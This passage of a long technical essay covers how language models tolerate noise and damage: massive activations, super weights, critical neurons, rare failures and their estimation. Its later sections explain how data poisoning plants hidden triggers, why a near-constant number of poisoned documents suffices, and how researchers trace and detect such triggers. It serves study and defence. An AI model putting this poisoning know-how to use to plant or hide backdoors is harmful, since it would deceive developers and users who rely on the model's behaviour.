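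The difference between 2 and 2.3 matters more for noise that spreads over many features. If the same formula held for n equally sensitive features at right angles to one another, noise spread evenly over all of them would have to be larger than a change along one feature by a factor of

n<sup>1/2 − 1/p</sup>

For 100 features, this is 1.35 at p = 2.3 and 2.15 at p = 3. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments only tested mixtures of two. But it suggests how a network could suppress random noise while passing on a change of the same size along a single feature.

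This selective correction doesn't protect against noise that looks like a feature. If interference along the direction for French is strong enough, later layers will respond as if the text were French, just as a brain can't distinguish differential correlations (correlated noise that mimics a change in the stimulus) from a real change. A model may therefore pass a test with random noise and still fail when an unusual input or an attacker shifts its activations along a feature's direction.

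Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might come from something other than error correction. For example, a network might return any unusual activation to the set of activations it normally produces, without treating individual features separately. In preliminary experiments, they found that some directions with a high exponent p didn't behave like features, so a high p isn't enough to identify a feature.

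### Tolerance to random damage

Damaged parts are another source of noise. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) studies neurons that fail at random and then output zero. In its simplest example, the output is the average of n neurons that should all have the value 1, and each fails with probability p. The output is too low by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. If a single neuron determines the output, the variance is about p, no matter how many unused neurons there are. With a failure rate of 0.1 percent and 10,000 neurons, the output typically varies by about 0.0003 if it averages all the neurons and by about 0.03 if it depends on only one.

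They prove that the variance also falls as 1/n in deeper networks if neighboring neurons compute similar things, the network is smooth enough, and failures are rare. This averaging does not remove the average loss of p. For further protection, they run several copies of the network and take the median of their outputs, which is closer to von Neumann's majority vote. If four of five copies output 1 and a broken one outputs 1,000, the mean is about 201 and the median is 1.

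Large enough errors overwhelm this tolerance even when they affect very few weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) took a model with 27 billion weights and replaced eight rows of one matrix with random numbers that had 200 times the usual spread. The damaged model solved almost none of its mathematics problems. The eight rows had the same total squared size as 320,000 ordinary rows, far more than the whole matrix contains, so the effective number of rows was about eight. An undamaged copy of the model, told only that some values were corrupt, located the faulty matrix and repaired it by writing new values into the affected rows, without training and without reading the original weights. The damaged copy regained 83 percent of the original accuracy on image tasks not used for the repair.

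### Repair, or a brake that eases off?

When researchers remove a component from a network, later components often change their output without retraining, which makes up for part of the loss. This "self-repair" appears in GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla, among others. The most systematic study of it concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that much of the apparent self-repair in networks comes from opposition that existed before the damage. Some components always counteract an earlier component, and when a researcher removes the earlier one, the opposition weakens. Similarly, if a car's brake always pressed in proportion to the engine's power, it would ease off when the engine lost half its power. The car would then slow down less than expected, even though nothing had been repaired.

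They tested this on four models that had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal λ in these core neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it carries no information about the answer, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. If components only switched on after a loss, their contribution should stay constant and then rise. Instead it followed a straight line,

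contribution to the right answer = own part + γλ

where γ is fixed for each component. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 68 had a γ clearly different from zero. For 52 of these it was negative, so they opposed the core and gave way as its signal weakened. Lines that the researchers had fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range.

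The measured amount of self-repair depends on how a component is removed. Setting a neuron to zero, setting it to its average, and copying its value from another text each give a different λ, which often also varies by prompt. Two studies of the same component in the same network could therefore report different amounts of self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues studied only true-or-false judgments at a single token and one well-known task in GPT-2 Small. In the GPT-2 task, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law, and all seven opposed the core. They also chose components whose effect on words like "true" and "false" was easy to read from the weights, so the proportion that oppose the core may be lower elsewhere.

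Constant opposition still makes the output less sensitive to a damaged component. Suppose the core adds 5 to the right answer's score at full signal and the opposing components subtract 2. Losing the core then lowers the score by 3 instead of 5. But the opposition shrinks the core's signal and noise by the same 40 percent, so it doesn't filter out noise as a threshold does.

### At the edge of a region

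A language model has to choose one token at each step, which creates a sharp boundary between candidates. Even if it always chooses the most likely token, two candidates can be so close in probability that a rounding error determines the choice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice, and the result is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Chips that run language models keep more digits, but the order of addition can change their results in the same way.

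In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

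The main cause was that servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so slightly change the sum. Inside a stable region, later layers would probably suppress such a tiny difference. But when two tokens are nearly tied, it changes which one the model produces. That token then becomes part of the model's input, and the texts can drift further apart.

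When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of the other requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. This change makes a model's answer to one exact prompt repeatable, but the near-tie remains, and a slightly different prompt can reverse the outcome.

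## Single neurons and weights with outsized influence

The eight corrupted rows disabled a model with 27 billion weights because researchers had filled them with huge random numbers. Ordinary training also produces a few outsized components. In some language models, a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest, and setting them to zero ruins the model. Deleting a single weight can do the same. These components are the best evidence for the objection that a network is unlike a gas because one part can matter so much. But an essential component isn't necessarily noisy, and the largest activations are nearly constant.

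### How unequal parts reduce the effective number

Suppose N components have independent errors with variances v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>N</sub>. The number of components that effectively share the noise is

effective number = (v<sub>1</sub> + … + v<sub>N</sub>)² / (v<sub>1</sub>² + … + v<sub>N</sub>²)

The effective number is N if all the variances are equal. If one of 10,000 components has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1, the variances add up to 19,999 and their squares to about 100 million, so the effective number is about 4. Yet the error of a plain average is only 0.014, compared with 0.010 if every component had a variance of 1. The formula has the same form as the earlier one for unequal weights, but it measures how evenly the components share the noise, regardless of how large the noise is.

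The shape of the error distribution changes much more. Suppose each component's error is usually zero, but on 1 percent of inputs it is ten times its standard deviation, in either direction. With 10,000 equal components, the sum is close to Gaussian, and an error at least six times the typical size occurs about twice in a billion inputs. With the one large component, it occurs on about one input in a hundred, because that component's rare errors outweigh the combined error of the others. A threshold that seems safe if the error is assumed to be Gaussian would then fail often.

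Averaging also works poorly when no component is always larger than the rest but extreme values are common. Suppose an error exceeds a large size x with a probability of about 1/x<sup>α</sup>, where α is between 1 and 2. The variance is then infinite, though the average still approaches its expected value. About one error in N is larger than N<sup>1/α</sup>, so the largest of N errors is probably about that size, and the whole sum is of the same order. Dividing by N gives

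typical error of the average ≈ N<sup>1/α − 1</sup>

For α = 1.5 and a million terms, the largest error is around 10,000 and the average is off by about 0.01, instead of the 0.001 that the 1/√N rule would give. Reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many terms. If we put the squared errors into the formula for the effective number, the result stays at about four however many terms there are. At α = 1, an average is no more accurate than a single term. (Martin's exponent for eigenvalues is larger by one for the same tail because it is defined differently.) Real activations have a maximum size, so their variance is finite, but a sum with too few terms to reach that limit behaves much as if the variance were infinite.

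Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports a kurtosis of about 140 for the activations of GPT-2 models trained with Adam, the usual method, which divides each weight's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients. Models trained with plain gradient descent, without this scaling, had a kurtosis of about 3. For a list of numbers with a mean near zero, the effective number based on their squares is their count divided by their kurtosis. The effective number is about a third of the activations with plain gradient descent and fewer than one in a hundred with Adam. Heavy tails are therefore not an inevitable result of size, although the models trained with plain gradient descent learned more slowly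 and had the highest perplexity.

### A few activations thousands of times larger than the rest

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median in its layer. When they ran a short sentence through LLaMA2-7B, a middle layer had about 40,000 activations with a median size of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The effective number calculated from the squares of all the activations is about 2.

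These values always appear in the same two of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In some other models, they also appear at words like "and" or "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that models use such tokens because they have little meaning to lose. The first token has the added advantage that every later token can attend to it.

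Massive activations seem to help attention heads that have no useful tokens to attend to. The weights that a head gives to the tokens must add up to one, so it can't give them all weights near zero. In many models, most of this weight goes to the tokens with massive activations, which are called attention sinks. Because the activations at these tokens are nearly the same in every text, the head adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text.

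### Essential but nearly constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations by changing them at layer 2, where they first appear. Setting these activations to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. But when the researchers fixed the massive activations at their averages over 100 other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 69 percent. The model's performance therefore depends on these activations being large, but not on how they vary from one text to another.

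This variation is large in absolute terms. Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, compared with 0.3 for a median activation. The second-largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83, so both vary by 5.5 percent of their average. This causes little noise because later layers first normalize each token's vector, dividing it by the typical size of its entries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that massive activations keep nearly fixed ratios to one another. If the two largest both rise by 5.5 percent, the divisor does too, and the normalized vector hardly changes.

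When 2,557 and −1,507 dominate a vector of 4,096 numbers, normalization divides every number by about 46. The two large values become about 55 and −32, and an ordinary activation of 0.2 becomes about 0.004. Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector at this token in every text.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table gives some of the models' perplexities on Wikipedia text.

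| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Fixed at their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Removing massive activations makes some models collapse and barely affects others, but fixing the activations at their average values is harmless in all seven models tested. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to tell in advance which models would collapse, though damage tended to be greater when the activations rose abruptly in the first few layers and fell abruptly in the last few.

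A sum can therefore have one effective number for noise and a very different one for damage. Suppose 9,999 components each contribute 1 to a sum and one contributes 10,000, and all of them have independent errors with variance 1. The effective number for noise is 10,000, since the large component is no noisier than the others. Now suppose each component fails with probability p and then contributes nothing. If μ<sub>i</sub> is the normal contribution of component i, the variance due to failures is p(1 − p) times the sum of the μ<sub>i</sub>². Relative to the square of the normal total, this is

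p(1 − p) / effective number for damage, where the effective number for damage = (Σμ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σμ<sub>i</sub>²

That number is about 4 here, so the sum tolerates failures only as well as four equal components would, even though it averages noise as well as 10,000 would.

### One layer and one input create them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how massive activations appear and disappear. One or two early layers add huge values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle of the network. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The middle layers typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same positions.

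In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations first appear in one particular layer of each model they studied. They looked most closely at Qwen3-4B. From that layer on, its first token's vector points in almost the same direction for very different texts. This direction can't be copied from a fixed input, because Qwen3-4B has no special token to mark the start of a text, so its first token can be any word. They think the lack of variation makes attention too rigid. When they masked some of the dimensions involved, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored slightly better, for example 54.3 instead of 53.8 percent on a broad test of knowledge.

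The jump can be so large because these models' feed-forward layers compute two weighted sums of the same input, pass one through a smooth function, and multiply the results, so the output can grow with the square of the input. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, each massive activation is roughly a large constant times the square of the input's component along one direction. This direction is nearly the same for all the massive activations in a model, so they appear together and keep fixed ratios.

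In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this account's assumption that the smooth function leaves its input almost unchanged. They found this roughly true in only one of the six models they examined. In all six, however, a single number in the input to the feed-forward layer controlled whether massive activations appeared.

In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is number 894 of the 2,048 inputs to the second layer's feed-forward part. When Mao and colleagues ran five random tokens through the model, this input was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the others. None of the first token's other inputs was larger than 2. They then replaced the whole input with random heavy-tailed numbers. Moving the largest number to position 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to position 0 or 1742 did not. The output rose from about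 40 to about 400 as they lowered the tail exponent from 5 to 1, which made the tail heavier and the number at position 894 larger.

They also proved that when one input x is very large, the layer's output is approximately x² times a fixed vector, which is a weighted sum of the 8,192 columns of a weight matrix. For input 894, a single column accounts for 99.98 percent of the squared coefficients. The effective number of columns for this input is 1.002 by the entropy formula Bereska and colleagues used to count features, while the average over all inputs corresponds to about 450. One input controls one column, which sets a few outputs, so no step averages out errors.

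### How they grow during training

The positions of massive activations vary between training runs. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed. All three developed a few outsized activations, but the three largest were at entirely different positions in each run. In the run they followed in detail, the eventual top three positions had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

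One explanation for why large activations grow is that they weaken gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so it receives gradients from all of them. Normalization divides a token's gradient by the token's overall size, so a very large token receives a much weaker signal. McClendon and colleagues tested this in a model with 51 million weights by removing large activations one at a time. As expected, the gradient multiplied by the token's size stayed nearly constant. But removing the largest activation changed the token's size by only about 5 percent, so in this small model it was one of several that mattered.

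Weight decay limits how large massive activations grow. When McClendon and colleagues continued training from near the peak, the typical size of the activations kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11 percent with it, even though the learning rate was constant. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the strength of weight decay, so four times as much decay would roughly halve it.

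The raw gradients that sustain the large activations are far too small to offset weight decay. Adam amplifies them because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so a small gradient that keeps the same sign can have a large effect. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 models trained with plain gradient descent have no heavy tails.

### Can a model do without them?

A trained model may depend on massive activations that a different design or training method would have made unnecessary. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each of GPT-2's attention heads its own learned constants, massive activations no longer formed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing how a model normalizes its vectors can suppress them without making language modelling worse. McClendon and colleagues describe work by Park and others, who used an optimizer other than Adam to train a model with 1.4 billion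 weights on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. Owen and colleagues also found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B under the standard definition.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations are functional. He tested the idea that they arise because one residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. His models have a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a protected stream, which they can only add to. The final prediction uses only the protected stream. If the idea were right, the protected stream would have no outliers.

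In a model with 290 million weights, the largest position in the protected stream was 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model. But that position was concentrated on the first token, where it was 3.4 times its average over all tokens. In the ordinary model, this ratio was 1.0. When Vemula added a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream, the ratio rose to 4.7. A model with 160 million weights also rebuilt the outlier.

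This shows that separating the two roles isn't enough to remove outliers, but it is weak evidence that models need them. Another of Vemula's models, which normalized the vectors that attention compares, reached a similar perplexity with an outlier only 6.8 times the median, and that outlier was much weaker on the first token than elsewhere. The protected stream may also have got its outlier from the scratch stream, which had one at the same position, since the connection between the streams started out as a plain copy. These findings don't really conflict with those from the outlier-free models, because those models changed the attention, normalization or optimizer that may cause outliers, while Vemula's two streams mainly changed where the model stores its results.

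### Masking a few critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights for small groups of neurons that the models can't do without. They added noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

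Masking three neurons was enough in six of the models. In Qwen2.5-72B, it raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000, and the model scored zero on all seven other tests. Gemma-7B's perplexity rose to about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, far worse than guessing every token at random. Three other models required 23, 28 and 45 neurons. These larger numbers may be overestimates, because the search masked every neuron down to a certain rank, including any that didn't matter. Qwen2.5-32B did not collapse completely. Masking 45 neurons raised its perplexity only from 7 to 101, and the search never found a set that raised it a hundredfold.

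Randomly chosen neurons matter far less. When Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 random neurons in three models with about 70 billion weights, perplexity rose only gradually. This agrees with the earlier results on tolerance to random damage, but it is weak evidence about the worst case. By their count, Qwen2.5-72B has over a billion neurons, so a random thousand would almost never include any of the three critical ones.

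The collapse is abrupt. In Llama-3.2-1B, masking any one of the four critical neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and masking any three raised it to at most 24.9. But masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues conclude that the neurons work as a unit. The result also means that they are redundant, since any one of the four is enough to prevent collapse. If each failed independently 1 percent of the time, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. However, an attacker who knows where they are, or a fault they share, can disable all four.

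Many of these neurons may be the ones that produce massive activations. They are mostly in the first and last few layers, among the outputs that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. The same neurons were critical for different kinds of text and different languages, as one would expect if their outputs were constant. Gemma-7B was also an extreme case for Owen and colleagues, who raised its perplexity to about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> by zeroing its massive activations. Qin and colleagues say the neurons are not outliers in size, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This result rules out rounding as the cause, but a massive activation would be just as essential at any precision. Fixing the neurons at their average values instead of zero would be a better test.

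Safety behavior can also depend on a few components, and training can make it more redundant. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) shows this for refusals.

### Super weights and their limits

Yu and colleagues had earlier identified even smaller points of failure, single weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. They found these "super weights" by looking for weights that produce sudden spikes in activations.

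*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, July 2026) confirmed the effect in five of the models that Yu and colleagues had studied. Setting one weight to zero in Mistral-7B made perplexity infinite and reduced accuracy on four-choice science questions from 80 to 26 percent, about the level of guessing. In OLMo-7B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 10 to 42,000, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73 to 61 percent. A model can apparently lose most of its ability to write and still often pick the right answer from four choices.

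Setting the two largest weights to zero changed almost nothing in five other models, most of them newer, including Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that super weights aren't universal, but they chose the weights in these models only by size, not by the activation spikes that Yu and colleagues used. A large weight does little if its input is always small. Removing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B was harmless, even though they are larger than those in OLMo-1B.

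Other evidence suggests that the search missed some critical weights. Both Llama-3.2 models collapse when their massive activations are set to zero, and Qin and colleagues found four critical neurons in each. Gemma-2-9B is a better candidate for a model without super weights, because removing its massive activations raised its perplexity only from 6.4 to 7.1.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the super weights and other highly ranked weights of OLMo-1B. When they trained 100 such weights, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61 to 25 percent, the level of random guessing, and training up to 8,192 of them didn't help. When they trained 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64 percent, though they ran this comparison only once. Training the highly ranked weights alone changed them by only about 8 percent on average, so even modest changes to outsized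 components can be very harmful. In ordinary training, the other weights can adjust at the same time.

### Damage and normal operation

Rounding is a more realistic kind of damage than setting a model's most important neurons to zero, because developers often store activations with fewer digits to save memory. Suppose a computer stores LLaMA2-7B's activations as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with one scale for all of them. If 127 stands for the largest activation, 2,622, each step is about 21, and any activation smaller than about 10 in magnitude rounds to zero. That would erase all but about 100 of the 40,000 activations. Practical methods therefore have to handle the outliers separately. Owen and colleagues mention that the massive activations in Gemma-3 can exceed the largest number a common 16-bit format can hold.

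Outsized activations may make an undamaged network more stable. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, proposed that these activations keep neurons away from the point where they switch on or off. Suppose a neuron replaces negative totals with zero and has a weight of 0.1 on an activation of 1,000, which adds 100 to its total. If the rest of the total varies by about 1, that variation can't switch the neuron off. The neuron passes the variation on instead of removing it as a threshold would, but its output can't change abruptly.

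They tested this by setting the largest activations to zero and attacking the networks with adversarial examples. The networks were an image classifier, ViT Tiny, and two language models, Pythia-160M and a small GPT trained on Shakespeare.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
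| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Removing the largest activations also brought more switching points close to the inputs, as the theory predicts. In Pythia-1.4B, massive activations and robustness to attack increased together during training.

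However, setting the largest activations to zero made all three networks much less accurate, and a damaged network might be easier to attack for other reasons. Fixing the activations at their averages would be more informative, because the network should stay robust if a large constant is protecting it. The proof also leaves out attention and normalization. Normalization matters here because it divides the massive activation by roughly its own size. Even with its massive activations intact, Pythia-160M kept only 6.6 percent of its predictions under attack.

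It is also unclear how widely the explanation applies. Fahradyan and colleagues found large activations at every token in the Pythia models, so every prediction could benefit. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at only one or two tokens in a text, so the neurons that process the other tokens would get no direct protection. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest testing whether models like LLaMA2-7B are easier to attack.

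## Rare inputs that change behavior

A language model can behave predictably on almost every input and still fail on one in ten million. Averaging over components reduces the random part of the network's response to each input, but it doesn't prevent these rare failures. If many components have learned to respond to a certain phrase, averaging makes that response more reliable too. A failure this rare also barely changes an average over inputs, such as the loss on a test set.

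### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p = 10<sup>−7</sup> of queries, and people send it n = 10<sup>8</sup> independent queries. The expected number of failures is np = 10, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−np</sup> = 1 − e<sup>−10</sup> ≈ 0.99995

A developer who tests this model on a million queries beforehand has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure. Evaluation sets typically contain only hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

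If a model passes n independent tests without failing, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate of 10<sup>−7</sup> therefore takes 30 million clean tests. For a 99 percent chance of no failure in 10<sup>8</sup> queries, the rate must be about 10<sup>−10</sup>, and confirming that would take 30 billion clean tests.

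Real queries aren't independent, because when someone finds a jailbreak, other people copy it. If failures came in batches of 1,000 copies, the expected number in 10<sup>8</sup> queries would still be 10, but the developer would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing any. The failure rate also depends on who is asking, since an attacker can put a phrase that appears in one ordinary query in a billion into every query they send.

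### Tracing a harmless trigger

Some rare failures have a trigger, an input pattern that switches a model into a behavior it otherwise doesn't show. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun et al., 2026) traces one through Gaperon-8B, an English and French language model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. Its developers planted a harmless trigger in the pretraining data, a phrase of three Latin words that the model splits into nine tokens. After this phrase, the model continues an English text in French 98.9 percent of the time.

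The researchers ran the model on prompts that ended with the trigger, then ran it again with random noise in place of the phrase, so that it stayed in English. In a third run they kept the noise but gave one component the activation it had had in the first run. The component's effect is

(score with the component restored − score with noise) / (score with the trigger − score with noise)

where the score measures how strongly the model favors French over English tokens as its next output.

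Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 collect the phrase at its last token. Among the 128 heads that the researchers tested one by one, none had an effect above about 3 percent, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 percent. With no head above 3 percent, the effective number of these ten heads is at least about seven, so no single head dominates. (The percentages aren't shares of one total. In a chain of steps, restoring a late step can bring back most of the behavior by itself, while restoring one of many early contributions brings back little.)

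Different heads may recognize different words of the phrase and add their results to the residual stream. This would explain why the order of the words hardly matters. The trigger works at least 96 percent of the time in four of the other five orders, and 70 percent of the time in reverse order. But when the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, which breaks up the words, the model favored French on only 12 percent of prompts.

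The trigger works without a dominant head because the heads' contributions add up instead of cancelling. Losing one of them should barely weaken the trigger, so the redundancy that protects a network's useful behavior can also protect a planted behavior.

In the middle layers, the signal stays in the residual stream at the phrase's last token. Replacing the activations at this position alone, in any layer tested, removes at least about 95 percent of the effect. Yet linear probes that recognize ordinary French classify these activations as English in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes French from English. The evidence is only suggestive, because that direction is poorly defined in most of these layers.

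In the last layer, the feed-forward part converts the signal into a preference for French tokens. Restoring its output alone brings back about 62 percent of the effect. So the trigger depends on many heads at the start, but it later depends on a single token position and largely on one layer. The researchers didn't measure the individual effects of the thousands of neurons in that layer's feed-forward part.

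The early layers alone show that a trigger can work through many small contributions acting together, without one dominant component. A search only for outsized weights or neurons could miss a trigger like this one.

### Borrowed machinery

A trigger could use its own circuits or take over ones the model already has. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared these possibilities in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, which also have a trigger for German. They ranked attention heads by how much more strongly each responded to the real trigger than to made-up Latin phrases of the same length, and then by how much each carried the output language in ordinary text.

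For each model and language, the overlap between the two top-ten lists was the number of heads in both lists divided by the number of distinct heads across them. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists would have an overlap below 0.01.

This is compatible with a signal that travels separately through the middle of the network. In the 8-billion-weight model, the three heads that stood out most for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, so the trigger's signal may reach the components that normally process language only near the end.

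It is less clear how much the models depend on the shared heads. When Lasnier and colleagues switched them off, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary German contexts. For French, the two larger models showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that French is close to a default for these models because their training data contained so much of it.

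In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the triggers. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, they found features that were active on all or nearly all prompts with a trigger and almost never on translation requests or ordinary training text. These features appeared in the attention heads' outputs, the feed-forward part's outputs and the residual stream. But changing the features in the attention or feed-forward outputs had little effect on which language the model answered in.

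Features in the residual stream gave much more control. In the best French case, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82 to 3 percent. Adding one feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89 percent of the time. For German, removing features cut the share from 92 percent to zero, but adding any one of them produced no German. The model had seen little German in training, so a single feature may not have been enough to make it switch to German.

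A feature that reliably detects a trigger can be useless for disabling it. Antoun and colleagues could choose features by comparing prompts with and without a known trigger, which an auditor usually can't do. When they trained autoencoders on text that didn't contain the trigger phrase, some features in layer 15 could still make the model switch to French. But replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction had already reduced the trigger's success rate to 16 percent, so they couldn't properly test whether removing those features would disable it.

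### Why clean data does not dilute a trigger

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a trigger stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. Those documents therefore made up a smaller share of the larger training sets. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with larger models getting more data. The same pattern held for fine-tuning.

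A simple model shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 if a document contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and let w be a weight that determines the response to the trigger. At each training step,

change in w = α × error × t

where α sets the speed of training. A clean document has t = 0, so it leaves w unchanged. Each poisoned document reduces the remaining error by a fraction α. If α is 0.05, then 100 poisoned documents leave 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 percent, of the original error, whether the rest of the training set contains a million clean documents or a billion.

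Clean data dilute the influence of a few unusual documents on behavior that all documents help determine, such as which language the model usually writes in. For example, a few French documents among millions of English ones have little effect on that choice. But if the model learns from a few documents to respond unusually to a particular phrase, clean documents that don't contain the phrase don't contradict that rule. Weakening the rule directly would require training documents in which the phrase appears and nothing unusual follows.

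Clean data can make a trigger phrase harder to notice. If every fine-tuning example contained the trigger and a French reply, the model might learn to always reply in French, which would be easy to notice. Adding English examples without the trigger teaches it to reply in French only when the phrase is present.

In a real network, the same weights serve many purposes, so later training on clean data can disturb w, and so can weight decay. The simple model ignores both effects, and it doesn't explain why larger models should need no more poisoned documents than smaller ones. Even if the number needed is nearly constant across model sizes, using too few can fail. The developers of Apertus, another model family, planted a German trigger using 50 conversations, each included twice. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the trigger didn't work reliably, possibly because there were too few examples.

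### Searching for failures too rare to sample

Random sampling gives a useful estimate of a failure rate only after it has found several failures. With n samples and a failure rate p, the relative error is about 1/√(np). Estimating the rate to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100 failures, or about a billion samples when p = 10<sup>−7</sup>.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating these probabilities with less computation than random sampling needs. Wu and Hilton tested them on transformers with one, two and four layers, using random strings of tokens drawn, for example, from Python code or Spanish text. Each rare output was a particular next token that the model would rank first with a probability between 10<sup>−9</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>. They estimated the reference probabilities from about 4.3 billion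 random inputs. Each method could use computation equivalent to 65,536 runs of the model, and with that many runs random sampling would find such an output less than once on average.

Importance sampling makes the rare output more common, then corrects for this. It draws inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p and weights each input x by p(x)/q(x). Suppose the output appears exactly when the last token of the input is a particular token with probability 10<sup>−7</sup>. If we choose that token half the time, half of the runs produce the output. Each of those runs counts as 10<sup>−7</sup>/0.5, or 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, so the average over all runs is 10<sup>−7</sup>, the output's true probability.

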